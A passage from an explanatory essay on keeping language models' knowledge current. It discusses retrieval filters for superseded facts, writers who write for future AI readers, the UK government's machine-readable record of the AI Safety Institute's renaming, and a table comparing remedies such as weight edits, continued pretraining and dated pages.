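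A store that records which facts have been replaced can avoid some of these errors. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes one that removes every fact marked as replaced before the model sees the results. This takes about 2 seconds per query, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for methods that have a language model check the results. To support historical questions, the store would have to keep the old facts with their dates and filter by the period asked about.

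In the same work, removing labels such as "outdated" from the old facts in an earlier test lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval by up to 14 points. Such labels are a flaw in a test because they give away the answer, but the result suggests that publishers can help models by adding them to old facts on public web pages.

### What the field can publish

Some writers already write with future models in mind. The essayist Gwern Branwen treats writing as "LLM-era self-preservation" in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, according to the introduction on his website. Dan Kagan-Kans's 2025 article on the practice, *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* in The American Scholar, also covers Branwen's advice. The magazine describes the aims as influencing AI and hedging "against human superfluousness".

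Scott Alexander is more doubtful in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. He accepts that a good summary can reach people through a model, but expects models to write equally good summaries within a few years. He also doubts that essays can change a model's opinions: if a model averages its training text, one essay on religion is "a drop in the ocean", and if it reasons for itself, the essay is unnecessary. The idea of writing so that a future AI can recreate him gives him "the creeps".

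His objections are weaker for facts about institutions. A model can't work out who became director of the Quillon Institute by reasoning, so someone has to publish it. There is also much less text on the subject for a new page to compete with. Even so, one more page about Tom Berg would raise his share of the 452 pages only from 4.4% to 4.6%. That would do little in pretraining, but the page may be all that a model with search needs.

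Goedecke points out in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans* that models train on far more discussion of a well-known post than on the post itself. He notes that GPT-5 describes coordination work as "glue work", a term that one talk made popular. By the same logic, an institute that changes its name should want other sites to report the change and correct their pages. Goedecke also advises writers to avoid paywalls and pages that are hard for crawlers to read, and sees no good evidence that a special style helps.

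Organisations can also publish their changes as structured data. The British government's website has a machine-readable record called *AI Safety Institute*, which includes these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `title` | AI Safety Institute | The old name |
| `govuk_status` | closed | The entry is no longer current |
| `govuk_closed_status` | changed_name | The reason is a change of name |
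| `closed_at` | 2025-02-14 | The date of the change |
| `superseding_organisations` | Link to the AI Security Institute's record | The successor |

Software needs to read these fields together. A program that used only the status would report that the institute had shut down. With the reason, date and successor, it could describe the change correctly and use the old name in answers about 2024 but not in answers about the present. A developer could also generate training documents from the same record.

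The record has no field for the institute's work, so it can't show that the institute stopped covering bias. It also lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the parent body. That was right in February 2025, but a program that copied it to the successor would now be wrong.

A small organisation could do much of this on an ordinary web page. The Quillon Institute could publish the sentence "Ana Ruiz was director from 2017 to January 2026, when Tom Berg succeeded her" and add a dated note to its older pages. It could do the same for its withdrawn argument about AI and hacking, and explain why it withdrew the argument. The British record has no field for that explanation.

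### Choosing a remedy

The remedies suit different kinds of outdated fact, and a developer can combine them. For example, a developer could use a probe that detects drifted facts to decide which questions need a search. Where nobody has tested a remedy on facts about AI safety, the entry in the second column is an inference from how the remedy works.

| Remedy | Outdated facts it can fix | Cost | Typical failure |
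|---|---|---|---|
| Date cue in the question | Those whose newer version is already in the weights | A few words | Can't supply a change the model never learned |
| Weight edit | One name or one office-holder | Low for each fact | Repeated edits damage the model, and related facts stay old |
| Continued pretraining | Anything that many new pages describe, including arguments and the meanings of words | A large training run for every update | Forgetting without replay; old facts return with it |
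| Synthetic documents | Changes with several consequences, including revised policies and withdrawn arguments | About a day for several hundred facts in a small model | Loses exact figures, and makes mistakes in the documents hard to correct |
| Retrieval | Any change that an accessible page records, however recent | A search for each question | Uses an outdated page, doesn't open the right one, or gives today's answer about the past |
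| Dated pages and succession records | Names, posts, closures and moves | Minutes for each change | Has little effect on training, and helps at answer time only if software finds and uses it |
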